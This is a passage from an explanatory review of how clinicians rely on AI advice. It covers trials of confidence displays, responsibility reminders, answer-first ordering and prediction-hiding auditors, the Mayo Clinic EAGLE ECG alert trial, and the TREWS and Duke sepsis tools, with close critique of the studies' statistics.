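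The nudge appeared when a physician opened the panel containing the recommendation. At the top was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. Below that, next to the recommendation, were an accuracy rating and a traffic light for the case at hand. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's record of the trial, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if their mean rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green if all three gave 100%. The standard AI warnings stayed on the screen even when the light was green.

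Qazi and colleagues report that physicians who had the nudge scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That figure averages all six cases, so it does not show whether the nudge helped physicians tell wrong advice from right. A gain of about 15 points on the three cases with flawed advice and no change on the others would produce this average, but so would a gain of about 20 points on the flawed cases and a loss of 5 on the rest. If the AI were wrong in only one case in ten, the second pattern would lower the average score by 2.5 points.

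Unlike a general warning, the traffic light at least gives physicians a reason to treat one recommendation differently from another. Its value depends on how well the three models spot errors. The researchers planted the errors in this trial, and these may be easier to find than the mistakes a language model makes by itself. GPT-5.1 was both the adviser and one of the three raters, so in normal use it might overlook its own mistake when giving advice and again when rating that advice.

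The nudge, a number and a coloured light, takes little time to read. The plan allowed about 75 minutes for the six cases with or without it, which limits the possible delay but does not show whether the nudge slowed anyone down. The researchers prepared every recommendation in advance, but a hospital using the same display for live advice would have to run three models on each one.

### Four other remedies and what they were tried on

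Both trials in Pakistan used a language model, which can give reasons for a physician to check against the case. A risk score usually gives the physician much less to check. Researchers have tested two of the four remedies below on language models. They tested the other two on risk scores or similar statistical models, but neither test involved real clinicians.

| Remedy | Who made the decisions | Source of the advice | Wrong advice |
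|---|---|---|---|
| Showing accuracy on similar past cases | Crowd workers | Model predicting income | 20%, a rate the researchers chose |
| Changing who is responsible | Hospital physicians | Language model (GPT-5.2) | The model's own errors, rate not reported |
| Judging before or after the AI | US physicians | Language model (GPT-4) | The model's own errors |
| Hiding doubtful predictions | Simulated clinicians | Emergency department risk scores | The scores' own errors |

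### Showing how the AI did on similar cases

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested showing users a model's accuracy on similar past cases. Knowing only that a model is 80% accurate overall does not help a user decide whether to believe it about a particular case. The 272 participants were US adults recruited through the website Prolific, not physicians. They judged whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year from details such as age, education and working hours.

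The AI was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. To find similar cases, the researchers trained a separate decision tree to predict the random forest's errors. This tree sorted people into groups of similar cases, and the screen showed the random forest's accuracy for that group, for example 82.5%, alongside its overall accuracy of 80%. The separate tree was only 66% accurate at predicting the random forest's errors, so its warnings were unreliable.

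Participants without AI scored 78.0% on average. Those who saw only the AI's prediction scored 79.0%, and those who were also told that the AI was 80% accurate scored 79.6%. Adding the model's confidence in each prediction brought the score to 82.5%, and adding its accuracy on similar cases brought it to 81.5%. Only these last two groups did significantly better than the group without AI. Their average scores were also slightly above the AI's own 80%.

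The AI was wrong in eight of the 40 cases that counted. In four of these, the confidence and similar-case figures were below 80%, a useful warning, but in the other four they were misleadingly high. The table gives the odds that participants followed the AI, relative to participants who saw only its prediction, so a value of 2 means the odds were twice as high.

| Extra information | AI right | AI wrong, useful warning | AI wrong, misleadingly high figure |
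|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy only | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Confidence in this prediction | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy on similar cases | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Telling people the AI's overall accuracy raised their reliance by about the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong, although the increases for wrong predictions were not statistically significant. The two case-specific figures helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones when they gave a useful warning, but worsened over-reliance when they were misleading. These effects roughly cancelled out across all eight errors, and neither figure significantly reduced how often people followed wrong predictions. The higher scores therefore came mainly from reduced under-reliance, as people accepted more of the correct predictions.

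*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a later paper by members of the same team, uses this experiment to make recommendations for physicians. It describes the similar-case figure as "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". This is true only in comparison with the confidence display (1.9 against 2.8), and the difference was not statistically significant. Compared with a prediction alone, the similar-case figure made people more likely to follow the AI's confident errors.

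There are other reasons to be careful about applying the result to a ward. Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, so they could work out how much weight to give the figures, whereas a clinician may never find out whether a patient would have developed sepsis without treatment. And if 30 in 100 patients with a risk score of 30% have the outcome, the clinician can already tell from the score how similar patients fared. A similar-case figure would add most for groups in which the score performs unusually badly. Reading the figure probably takes a few seconds, but Behzad and colleagues give only an overall median of about 15 minutes for the whole session, not a time for each display.

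### Changing who is responsible

In the cockpit research of the 1990s, telling pilots they would be held accountable had no significant effect. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether the effect of such a message depends on its timing and on whether the responsibility is shared. They randomly assigned 105 licensed hospital physicians to four groups and analysed the 96 who passed attention checks, 24 in each group.

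The physicians diagnosed ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination. For each case, they gave a first diagnosis, saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasoning, and could revise their answer if the two diagnoses differed. The control group read nothing about responsibility. The second group read that they carried full responsibility, and the third group read that they shared it equally with the AI's developers. Physicians in the fourth, "dynamic" group saw a reminder about responsibility when they disagreed with the AI.

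Final accuracy was 59.2% in the control group and 59.6% with full responsibility. It was 49.6% with equal responsibility, a drop that fell just short of statistical significance. The dynamic group reached 71.7%, 12.5 percentage points above the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Its members' confidence also matched their accuracy most closely, with a gap of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.15 in the control group and 0.38 with equal responsibility.

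The four groups' first diagnoses were about equally accurate, and the equal and dynamic groups both revised their diagnoses more often than the control group, to a similar extent. Yet the accuracy of these two groups' final diagnoses differed by 22 points, so the physicians who got a reminder at the moment of disagreement seem to have been better at choosing when to change their minds. However, Liu and Wu did not plant errors in the AI's advice and do not report how often GPT-5.2 was right. If it was usually right, the reminder may just have led physicians to accept more good advice.

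Liu and Wu did not report how long the physicians took. Physicians in the dynamic group reported a lower mental workload than those in the control group, but ten cases are too few to show what happens when the reminder becomes routine. Liu and Wu suggest that alert fatigue could weaken its effect. The reminder also does nothing when the physician and the AI make the same mistake, and the software can detect a disagreement only if the physician has recorded a judgement first.

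### Judging before or after the AI

Clinicians might be less easily swayed by an AI's answer if they commit to their own first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared physicians who answered before seeing an AI's analysis with physicians who saw it first. The trial ran between December 2024 and January 2025 with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. A version of GPT-4 was set up to analyse each case separately from the physician and then summarise where the two agreed and disagreed. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's analysis first. The other 43 answered using only conventional resources, then kept or revised their answers after seeing the analysis.

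The second group scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. Physicians who saw the analysis first scored 85%. The 3-point difference between the groups' final scores was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that would most affect a patient, physicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

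Judging first did not make physicians more accurate. This isn't surprising, because the AI scored 87% by itself and the trial included no planted errors, so whichever order led physicians to follow the AI more was likely to produce higher accuracy. The nudge trial favoured scepticism because half of the advice was wrong. Neither trial shows what would happen with a score that is wrong at some other rate, and the trial by Everett and colleagues cannot show whether judging first helps clinicians reject wrong advice.

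When physicians answered first and then consulted the AI, their score for final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, or about 8%. That rate is within the range of harmful reversals in the older medical studies, although in 11 of the 12 cases the physician lost only one point out of four.

The order of answering also affected the AI's output. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI had answered first. Physicians in the answer-first group had pasted their answers into the software, and these sometimes influenced its output even when it was instructed to ignore them. If the AI repeats a physician's mistaken diagnosis, it cannot help correct the mistake. This should be less of a problem for a risk score computed from vital signs and laboratory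 results, because its inputs do not include the physician's opinion.

Physicians took an average of 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when the AI went first, a difference that was not statistically significant. After the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds and became significant. An extra minute or so may be reasonable for a difficult diagnosis, but clinicians could not spend it on every patient each time a sepsis score recalculates. A nurse also cannot judge first when the alert is what draws attention to the patient. The method is better suited to a score that clinicians consult at a fixed point, such as discharge. Using it there would also give hospitals a record of the clinician's first judgement, which they usually lack.

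### Hiding doubtful predictions

The remedies so far rely on clinicians to notice a warning and act on it. Another approach is to hide the predictions most likely to mislead them. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues tested this in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026), using emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They built a triage risk score, which estimated the chance that a patient would die or go to intensive care within 24 hours, and a discharge risk score, which estimated the chance of a return within 30 days. They then trained "auditor" models to find predictions that were probably wrong or highly uncertain, and hid those.

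The researchers simulated the clinicians. They took the real triage category or discharge decision from each record and used two rules to determine whether the score would have changed it. Under the first rule, the simulated clinician always accepted the score for patients who were elderly, took several drugs, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint, and accepted it 20% of the time for everyone else. Under the second, the simulated clinician accepted a prediction only if it was that the patient was worse off than the clinician had thought.

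The table shows the AUROC for each task. The last column gives the range across three auditors.

| Task | Score alone | Clinician alone | All predictions shown | Doubtful ones hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Nashville | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |
| Discharge, Nashville | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |

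At discharge, clinicians did better than the score. Showing them every prediction made their decisions much worse, and hiding the doubtful predictions prevented most or all of that harm. At triage, the score did better than the clinicians, and hiding predictions removed most of the benefit of showing them. The researchers also tested an artificial score that was right 95% of the time. At triage in Nashville, it raised the AUROC to 0.941 when clinicians saw every prediction, but to no more than 0.842 when an auditor hid some of them.

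An auditor that was good at telling right predictions from wrong ones would also have preserved the gains at triage. Most of these results look more like a general reduction in reliance, because hiding predictions moved decisions back towards what the clinicians would have done alone, whether that was better or worse. Discharge in Nashville is a partial exception, since clinicians with the best auditor did slightly better than clinicians alone.

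A hospital would therefore need to know whether its clinicians or the score did better at a task before hiding anything. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that old records may not give a fair answer, because rapid treatment can make a correct triage decision look like a mistake.

Hiding predictions should take no extra clinician time, since it leaves less to read, but staff must maintain the auditor, which can become outdated as patients and treatments change. The larger uncertainty is how real clinicians would interpret a missing prediction. The simulated clinicians were designed never to take a low score as reassurance, so the study provides no evidence about omission errors. Brown and colleagues warn that clinicians might ignore a score that appears only some of the time, or trust it too much when it does appear because they know the software hides doubtful predictions. Unless the display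 marks hidden predictions, clinicians will not be able to distinguish a patient whose high score was suppressed from one who never triggered an alert.

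## The Mayo Clinic ECG alert in 45 clinics and hospitals

The remedies above were tested on written cases, survey tasks and simulated clinicians. Between August 2019 and March 2020, Mayo Clinic, a large non-profit hospital group in the United States, ran a trial with real patients, some of whom their doctors had known for years. Its software calculated a risk score for every patient but showed it to only about half of the clinicians. Comparing the two groups shows how many decisions the score changed, which a hospital usually can't tell from its own records.

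The score is used to detect weak pumping by the heart. Doctors measure pumping strength by the ejection fraction, the percentage of blood that leaves the heart with each contraction, and the trial counted 50% or less as low. Some people with a low ejection fraction have no symptoms, and early treatment can delay heart failure. The standard test is an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, but an electrocardiogram (ECG) is faster and cheaper, and doctors order ECGs for many reasons. Mayo Clinic trained a neural network to estimate from a routine ECG whether the ejection fraction is likely to be low.

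Clinicians saw a positive or negative result, not a percentage. According to Mayo Clinic's 2022 press release *High adopters of AI-enabled screening tool*, a negative report recommended no further testing, and a positive one recommended that the clinician "consider ordering an echocardiogram". A positive result also triggered an email, followed by reminders if the clinician neither ordered the scan nor gave a reason for rejecting the advice.

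### What the alert changed

The trial, called EAGLE, appeared as *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021). The researchers randomly assigned 120 primary care teams in 45 clinics and hospitals to receive the results or to continue as usual. They assigned whole teams so that close colleagues were always in the same group. The trial included 22,641 adult patients with no earlier diagnosis of heart failure.

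Sources differ on the number of clinicians. Mayo Clinic's 2021 press release, *Trial demonstrates early AI-guided detection of heart disease in routine practice*, gives 348. The trial paper lists 181 clinicians with access to the results and 177 without, a total of 358, which matches the 2022 release. The lower figure is probably a mistake.

Clinicians with access diagnosed low ejection fraction within 90 days in 2.1% of their patients, compared with 1.6% for those without it, or about five more diagnoses per 1,000 patients. About three of the five came from the 6% of patients whom the software flagged. The other two came from patients it did not flag and may be due to chance, since both groups of clinicians scanned those patients about equally often. The echocardiogram counts below are from Thao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms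 for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*.

| | Clinicians saw the result | Clinicians did not |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 692 | 664 |
| Had an echocardiogram | 343 (49.6%) | 253 (38.1%) |
| New diagnosis of low ejection fraction | 19.5% | 14.5% |
| Patients not flagged | 10,881 | 10,404 |
| Had an echocardiogram | 1,879 (17.3%) | 1,764 (17.0%) |

The alert led to about 11.5 extra scans per 100 flagged patients, which is nearly one in five of the patients who would otherwise have gone without. Clinicians who saw the alert scanned about half of their flagged patients, but clinicians who never saw it scanned 38.1% of the same kind of patient, so most of those scans would have happened anyway. A hospital with only the middle column could not see this and might report that its clinicians followed the alert half the time. The alert's effect was larger for outpatients, 49.2% of whom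 had a scan with the alert and 30.5% without it, so it must have been smaller for patients in hospital or the emergency department, where doctors were already looking harder.

The extra scans seem to have been worthwhile. Assuming every diagnosis came from an echocardiogram, about 39% of the scans in flagged patients showed a low ejection fraction when clinicians saw the alert, compared with 38% when they did not. That share would have dropped if the alert had mainly prompted unnecessary tests.

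It is much harder to say whether clinicians relied on the alert too little. In the group with alerts, 349 flagged patients had no echocardiogram, so nobody knows how many of them had a low ejection fraction. Thao and colleagues assumed about 34% in their cost model, based on earlier validation studies. Yet only 22% to 23% of the flagged patients who had a scan met that model's stricter definition, an ejection fraction of 40% or less. If clinicians chose sensibly whom to scan, the unscanned patients may have been at even lower risk.

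The last row of the table gives a rough check for omission errors. Clinicians who could see negative results scanned just as many of the unflagged patients as those who could not. This is only partly reassuring, because negative results didn't generate an email. Clinicians had to open the report in the health record to find one, and in interviews they said they rarely did.

### High and low adopters

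Rushlow, Croghan and colleagues (2022), in *Clinician Adoption of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm*, compared clinicians within the group that received alerts. They counted an alert as adopted if the clinician ordered an echocardiogram within three months, according to AuntMinnie's *AI recommendations lead to more diagnoses of low LVEF*. The analysis covers 165 of the 181 clinicians, possibly because the other 16 had no flagged patients.

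Mayo Clinic's 2022 release says that clinicians varied widely in how often they followed the recommendation. According to Cardiovascular Business, "high adopters" were those who ordered the scan at least 64.3% of the time. Forty-one clinicians met that cut-off and 124 did not. The unusually specific cut-off and the fact that about a quarter of the clinicians met it suggest that the researchers defined high adopters as the top quarter.

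High adopters diagnosed low ejection fraction in 33.9% of their flagged patients and low adopters in 16.9%. Mayo Clinic's headline finding was that high adopters were twice as likely to make the diagnosis. These percentages imply an odds ratio of about 2.5, but Rushlow and colleagues report 1.62 (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.17), presumably because they adjusted for differences between the groups. Starting from 16.9%, an odds ratio of 1.62 gives a diagnosis rate of about 25%, not 34%.

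Even the smaller figure does not measure the effect of adopting the alert, because clinicians must order echocardiograms to count as high adopters, and the echocardiogram is also how patients get the diagnosis. For example, two clinicians might never read the software's emails. Each has ten flagged patients, four of them with a low ejection fraction. One orders echocardiograms for eight of the ten and the other for four, both choosing patients at random. On average, the first will find 3.2 cases and the second 1.6. The first counts as a high adopter with twice the diagnosis rate, even though the software influenced neither of them.

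Rushlow and colleagues argue that high adopters were not just ordering more tests for everyone. AuntMinnie reports that the two groups ordered scans equally often after a negative result, and that high adopters ordered only 35% more scans for flagged patients. If scans had led to a diagnosis equally often in both groups, 35% more scans would have raised the diagnosis rate from 16.9% to about 23%. The high adopters' rate was higher than that, so their scans were more likely to lead to a diagnosis, at least before any adjustment.

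That could mean they used the alert more skilfully, or that they had different patients. A flagged patient who is short of breath is more likely to get an echocardiogram and more likely to have a weak heart, so a clinician who sees several such patients will score high on both measures. Low adopters may have had patients who needed echocardiograms for other reasons, such as a heart murmur or planned surgery, and those scans would reveal fewer weak hearts.

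Researchers could use EAGLE's control group to check whether the alert explains the difference in diagnosis rates between "high" and "low" adopters. The software also scored the ECGs of patients whose clinicians never saw the results, so researchers could divide those clinicians using the same 64.3% cut-off. The alert could not have caused any difference in diagnosis rates between those two groups. Rushlow and colleagues, however, analyzed only clinicians who received alerts.

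Chance also affects which clinicians count as high adopters, because the 165 clinicians had only 692 flagged patients among them, or about four each. A clinician who orders the scan for half of such patients in the long run has a 31% chance of ordering it for at least three of any four, which is enough to count as a high adopter. This comparison did not include the statistical methods needed to separate real differences from chance.

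High adopters of the alert were more often nurse practitioners or physician assistants than doctors, and worked more often in family medicine than in internal medicine. Their patients tended to have less complex illnesses. Clinicians' age, gender, years of experience and number of patients were not significantly related to adoption. The traits linked to high adoption probably overlap, since a practice may send its simpler cases to nurse practitioners, so it is unclear which of them matters.

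The finding concerns the patients, but the 2022 press release describes high adopters as "less experienced in dealing with complex patients", which makes low adoption sound like a habit of experienced doctors. A simpler explanation is that an echocardiogram is less useful for someone who is already seriously ill with something else, so some of the low adopters may have been right to ignore the alert.

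### Why clinicians did not order the scan

Interviews with clinicians in the trial support this reading. Barry (2022), in *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, reports on 29 clinicians from the five teams that had followed the recommendation most often and the five that had followed it least. Neither the interviewers nor the clinicians knew which group a team belonged to, and the researchers found out only after coding all the transcripts.

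One clinician received an alert for a patient with end-stage liver failure. Another kept getting alerts for patients with known heart disease and said, "After the first couple of doing that, I started almost disregarding." This clinician had good reason to dismiss the first few alerts but then started to discount the rest, which is how under-reliance can begin. Clinicians also wanted guidance on when to repeat an echocardiogram for a patient who had already had one.

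Clinicians repeatedly mentioned workload. The email usually arrived when the patient was not in the room, so they had to look up the chart and call the patient to act on it. One clinician said that ordering the scan during a visit would have been easy, but that the alert instead added a half-hour call to the day. The reminders irritated clinicians and left them unsure which alerts they had already dealt with. Alerts also went to the primary care clinician when someone else had ordered the ECG, for example in the emergency department, and it wasn't clear who should follow up.

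*Clinical trial design data for electrocardiogram artificial intelligence-guided screening* (Yao, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) describes Mayo Clinic's four months of design work on the report, which included interviews, observation of clinicians at work and a test by five clinicians on real patient data. But security, regulatory and technical obstacles kept the alert out of the health record, and clinicians seldom went from the email to the report. Some had not watched the training video or could not remember where to find the report.

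Clinicians also worried about the cost of echocardiography and access to it. They feared that many new orders would delay urgent scans, and some doubted that the benefit justified the price. Thao and colleagues later estimated that the programme would cost $27,858 for each extra year of life in full health, and $1,651 for outpatients, assuming a price of $1,801 per echocardiogram. Both estimates are well below their cost-effectiveness limit of $100,000. However, they are lifetime projections from 90 days of trial data, and Mayo Clinic holds a patent on the technology.

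Clinicians also found the result awkward to explain. One disliked the idea of a cold call to tell a patient that a computer suspected heart failure. Another described a patient asking why such a good doctor had missed the problem. The interviews contain little about what patients wanted, although their wishes must have affected some orders. The trial's measure of adoption would be the same for a patient who declined the scan after hearing the price as for one whose clinician had never read the email.

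This helps explain why clinicians left half of the flagged patients without a scan. It does not explain why some teams followed the alert more than others, because Barry and colleagues found no prominent differences between the interviews with high-adopting and low-adopting teams. Perhaps every team faced the same obstacles but some faced them more often, which a list of themes would not show. The researchers also did not compare interviews from rural clinics with those from academic centres, although EAGLE included both. A rural clinic with no echocardiography on site might well order fewer scans, but that is a guess.

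The reminders asked clinicians why they rejected the recommendation, and their answers could have filled part of this gap. Studies seldom publish such data. Naye, Ouellet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, reviewed 11 studies, including EAGLE, and concluded that none reported how often clinicians agreed with, overrode or relied on the AI. Rushlow's measure of adoption comes close, but it counts orders regardless of why clinicians placed them.

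### Later trials of ECG alerts

A Taiwanese trial shows that a count of orders can be misleading. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a similar alert, shown on the doctor's screen, in 13,631 inpatients whose doctors were not cardiologists. The researchers randomised patients instead of doctors, so the same doctor could see alerts for some patients and not for others.

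Among flagged patients, 13.0% received a new diagnosis of low ejection fraction with the alert and 8.9% without it. Yet doctors ordered echocardiograms for 231 of the 629 flagged patients with the alert (37%) and 248 of the 583 without it (43%), a difference that Tsai and colleagues did not find statistically significant. The share of these scans that found a low ejection fraction was 34.2% with the alert and 20.2% without it, although by Mayo Clinic's measure of adoption, these doctors would seem to have ignored the alert.

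Tsai and colleagues think that the alert led doctors to consult cardiologists, who then chose better candidates for the scan. Consultations rose from 23.5% to 29.3% of flagged patients, but the researchers examined consultation rates only after seeing the results. If they are right, doctors relied on the alert by consulting a colleague, which would not show up in an audit of test orders.

The gain in diagnoses looks fairly solid. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, a meta-analysis from October 2026, pooled EAGLE, the Taiwanese trial and a smaller one from Nigeria. New diagnoses were 36% more common with the AI (95% confidence interval 12% to 64%). *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, a review from August 2026, points out that neither EAGLE nor the Taiwanese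 trial was designed to test whether patients live longer or better as a result.

A successor to EAGLE was the study best placed to explain variation between sites. In *A multicenter pragmatic implementation study of AI-ECG-based clinical decision support software*, Lopez-Jimenez, Alger and colleagues (2025) planned a trial in five American health systems with more than 32,000 patient encounters. The alert would appear inside the health record when a clinician opened the patient's chart, which would remove one of the main complaints about EAGLE. They expected to recruit about 790 clinicians, including cardiologists, and planned to compare high and low adopters again. Anumana, the company that licenses Mayo Clinic's algorithm, registered the trial as *A Multicenter Pragmatic Implementation Study of ECG-AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Software*. The registry now lists it as terminated, with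 11,610 patients enrolled.

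## The sepsis tools at Johns Hopkins and Duke

Mayo Clinic's researchers could count the scans that clinicians ordered, but those orders reveal little about what the clinicians thought of the alerts. At Johns Hopkins, a hospital group in Maryland and Washington, D.C., clinicians respond to each alert from the sepsis tool by recording whether they think the patient has sepsis. Over two years, they responded for about 28,000 patient visits. For its own tool, Sepsis Watch, Duke University Hospital in North Carolina had nurses phone the doctors. Researchers interviewed clinicians at both places, so clinicians' opinions of a sepsis score can be compared with how they used one.

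### How TREWS works

The Johns Hopkins tool, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), computes a risk score from vital signs, laboratory results, clinical notes and medical history. When the score reaches the alert threshold, an icon appears in the clinician's patient list. The icon does not block the screen, and nobody gets a page or a phone call.

Clicking the icon opens a page in the patient's chart that lists the measurements the model used, with stars next to the most important ones. To choose the stars, the software replaces each measurement with the population average, recalculates the risk, and picks the measurements whose replacement changes the risk most (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022, *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*). The clinician then confirms that the patient has sepsis, dismisses the alert, or pauses it until there is more information, and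 can order treatment from the same page. A nurse may look at the alert first and pass it on, but a doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant has to make the decision.

All five hospitals in the study used the same model with different thresholds. Before each launch, the team chose the threshold that would have caught 80% of that hospital's past sepsis cases. This keeps sensitivity roughly equal between hospitals but lets the PPV vary. If the model ranks patients less well at one hospital, the threshold there has to be lower to reach 80%, and more of the alerts will be false. Clinicians there should then dismiss more alerts, even if their judgement is as good as that of clinicians elsewhere.

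### Two years of recorded verdicts

Between April 2018 and March 2020, TREWS screened 469,419 hospital visits and flagged 31,591. The Johns Hopkins researchers later searched the records for signs of infection and organ failure close together in time, and counted 9,805 visits with sepsis. TREWS had flagged 8,033 of these, a sensitivity of 82%. About 25% of all the visits it flagged met this definition of sepsis (its PPV).

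The researchers measured adoption mainly by whether a clinician entered a verdict on the TREWS page. Clinicians did so for 89% of alerts, 73% within three hours and 53% within one hour. Henry and colleagues note that for most systems, either users respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts or the hospital needs dedicated staff to handle them.

Clinicians who responded to an alert did not always agree with it. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the patients they evaluated, and in 71% of those who had sepsis according to the later search. These percentages are enough to reconstruct the whole table, with some rounding.

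| | Sepsis in later search | No sepsis in later search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician confirmed sepsis | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 |
| Clinician did not confirm | about 2,200 | about 15,400 | 17,599 |
| Total evaluated | about 7,600 | about 20,650 | 28,243 |

The clinicians did not accept every alert. They confirmed alerts for 71% of the patients with sepsis and about 25% of those without it. About 27% of the patients they evaluated had sepsis, compared with 51% of those whose alerts they confirmed, so their judgement nearly doubled the PPV. However, they did not confirm the alerts for about 2,200 patients who had sepsis.

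Those 2,200 cases can't safely be called under-reliance, nor can the 5,256 in the top row be called over-reliance. A verdict describes the patient at one moment, and a patient who doesn't have sepsis then may develop it hours later. The later search can also be wrong, because a patient whose infection was treated early may never have developed the organ failure that the search looked for. The log also has no record of what clinicians thought before the alert, so it can't be used to tell whether the alert changed their judgement.

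The table also leaves out the 1,772 patients with sepsis whom TREWS never flagged. Clinicians could enter an assessment only when there was an alert, so the log cannot be used to determine whether the absence of an alert reassured them.

### Unanswered alerts and dismissed ones

The researchers examined what made clinicians respond by looking at 3,775 patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before the alert and received antibiotics within a day after it. This restriction was sensible because an earlier order suggests that a doctor already suspected an infection, so the alert could change little. Clinicians entered a verdict within three hours for 80% of these patients.

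Timely response depended more on who received the alert than on the patient. Emergency department clinicians were 1.22 times as likely as those on the wards to respond in time, and clinicians who had recently used the tool were 1.22 times as likely as those who had not. A ratio of that size could mean, for example, response rates of 85% and 70%. Clinicians also responded more often during the day shift and when the patient was over 70, and less often when their unit had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours, which is consistent with alert fatigue. The severity of the patient's illness made no significant difference.

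Severity did affect clinicians' verdicts once they had opened the alert. The researchers examined 2,463 patients with sepsis whose alerts clinicians had judged promptly and who had a long course of antibiotics, usually at least four days, which makes a real infection more likely. Clinicians had dismissed the alert for 712 of them, or 29%. Dismissals were more common when key symptoms of sepsis were missing, when the patient was younger, and when the patient was severely ill in general. They were also more common on evening and night shifts, and less common among emergency clinicians and recent users.

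The clinical pattern is understandable. Without the typical symptoms, a doctor has little to confirm, and in a very sick patient something else may explain the abnormal results. But a second opinion from software might add the most for these patients. The night-time pattern is harder to defend. The researchers suggest that busy staff may think it quicker to dismiss an alert than to complete the page, although night staff may also know the patients less well.

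A model that Hoff and Bashir proposed in 2015 may help explain why recent users would respond more. It divides trust in automation into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines. Situational trust depends on the setting, such as the workload or the difficulty of the task. Learned trust comes from experience with the system or similar ones.

Recent use looks like learned trust, since clinicians who have tried the tool may have found it useful. But it could equally be dispositional, because someone who likes such tools will respond to most alerts and so will usually have responded to one recently. The emergency department result is also hard to classify. Emergency clinicians spend more time in the health record and follow stricter sepsis protocols, which are situational factors, but they also receive most of the first alerts and so get more practice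 with the tool.

Practice sessions should help a hospital with low adoption if trust is mostly learned, but would do much less if some clinicians simply dislike software. Tracking individual clinicians in the logs could help separate these explanations by showing whether the same person responds more often after a recent use than after a long gap.

### Whether prompt confirmation saves lives

When a clinician confirmed an alert within three hours, the adjusted median time from alert to first antibiotic order for patients with sepsis was 1.85 hours shorter (95% confidence interval 1.66 to 2.00) than when the clinician dismissed the alert or did not evaluate it in time. In a companion study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2022, Adams and colleagues examined deaths among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for the patient's presentation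 and severity, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

Neither figure measures the effect of the alert, because doctors who confirm sepsis believe the patient has it and would order antibiotics quickly with or without TREWS. The comparison group contains the patients whose doctors had doubts or were busy elsewhere. Judging by the dismissal results, those patients were more often severely ill, without typical symptoms, or seen at night. Adams and colleagues could adjust for differences in the health record, but not for what doctors noticed at the bedside and didn't record.

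An invented example shows how much this could matter. Among 200 patients with sepsis whose records look alike, 100 are straightforward cases at the bedside, with a 10% risk of death, and 100 are confusing cases, with a 20% risk. Clinicians promptly confirm 80 of the straightforward cases and 50 of the confusing ones, but confirming does not affect survival. On average, 18 of the 130 confirmed patients will die (13.8%), as will 12 of the other 70 (17.1%). The gap is 3.3 points, the same as in the study, even though confirming had no benefit.

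Only a large hidden difference could produce that gap, one that doubled the risk of death among patients whose records look the same. Some of the real gap may therefore be a benefit of earlier treatment, but the study can't show how much.

Adams and colleagues ran a cohort study of TREWS and did not randomly assign patients or clinicians. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, contrasts TREWS with a widely used commercial score and incorrectly describes the evidence for TREWS as a "trial" that "showed reduced sepsis mortality". Johns Hopkins and two of the TREWS researchers stand to earn money from the tool through a licence with the company Bayesian Health.

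*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review from August 2025, describes a cluster-randomised trial of a different machine-learning sepsis alert at a single centre in Thailand. With the alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arriving in the emergency department, compared with about 60% under standard care. This is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment moderately.

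### Duke's nurses

An older early-warning score at Duke had sent busy nurses so many alerts that they ignored most of them. The designers of Sepsis Watch, which launched in Duke's emergency department in November 2018, put a person between the score and the doctor. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works.

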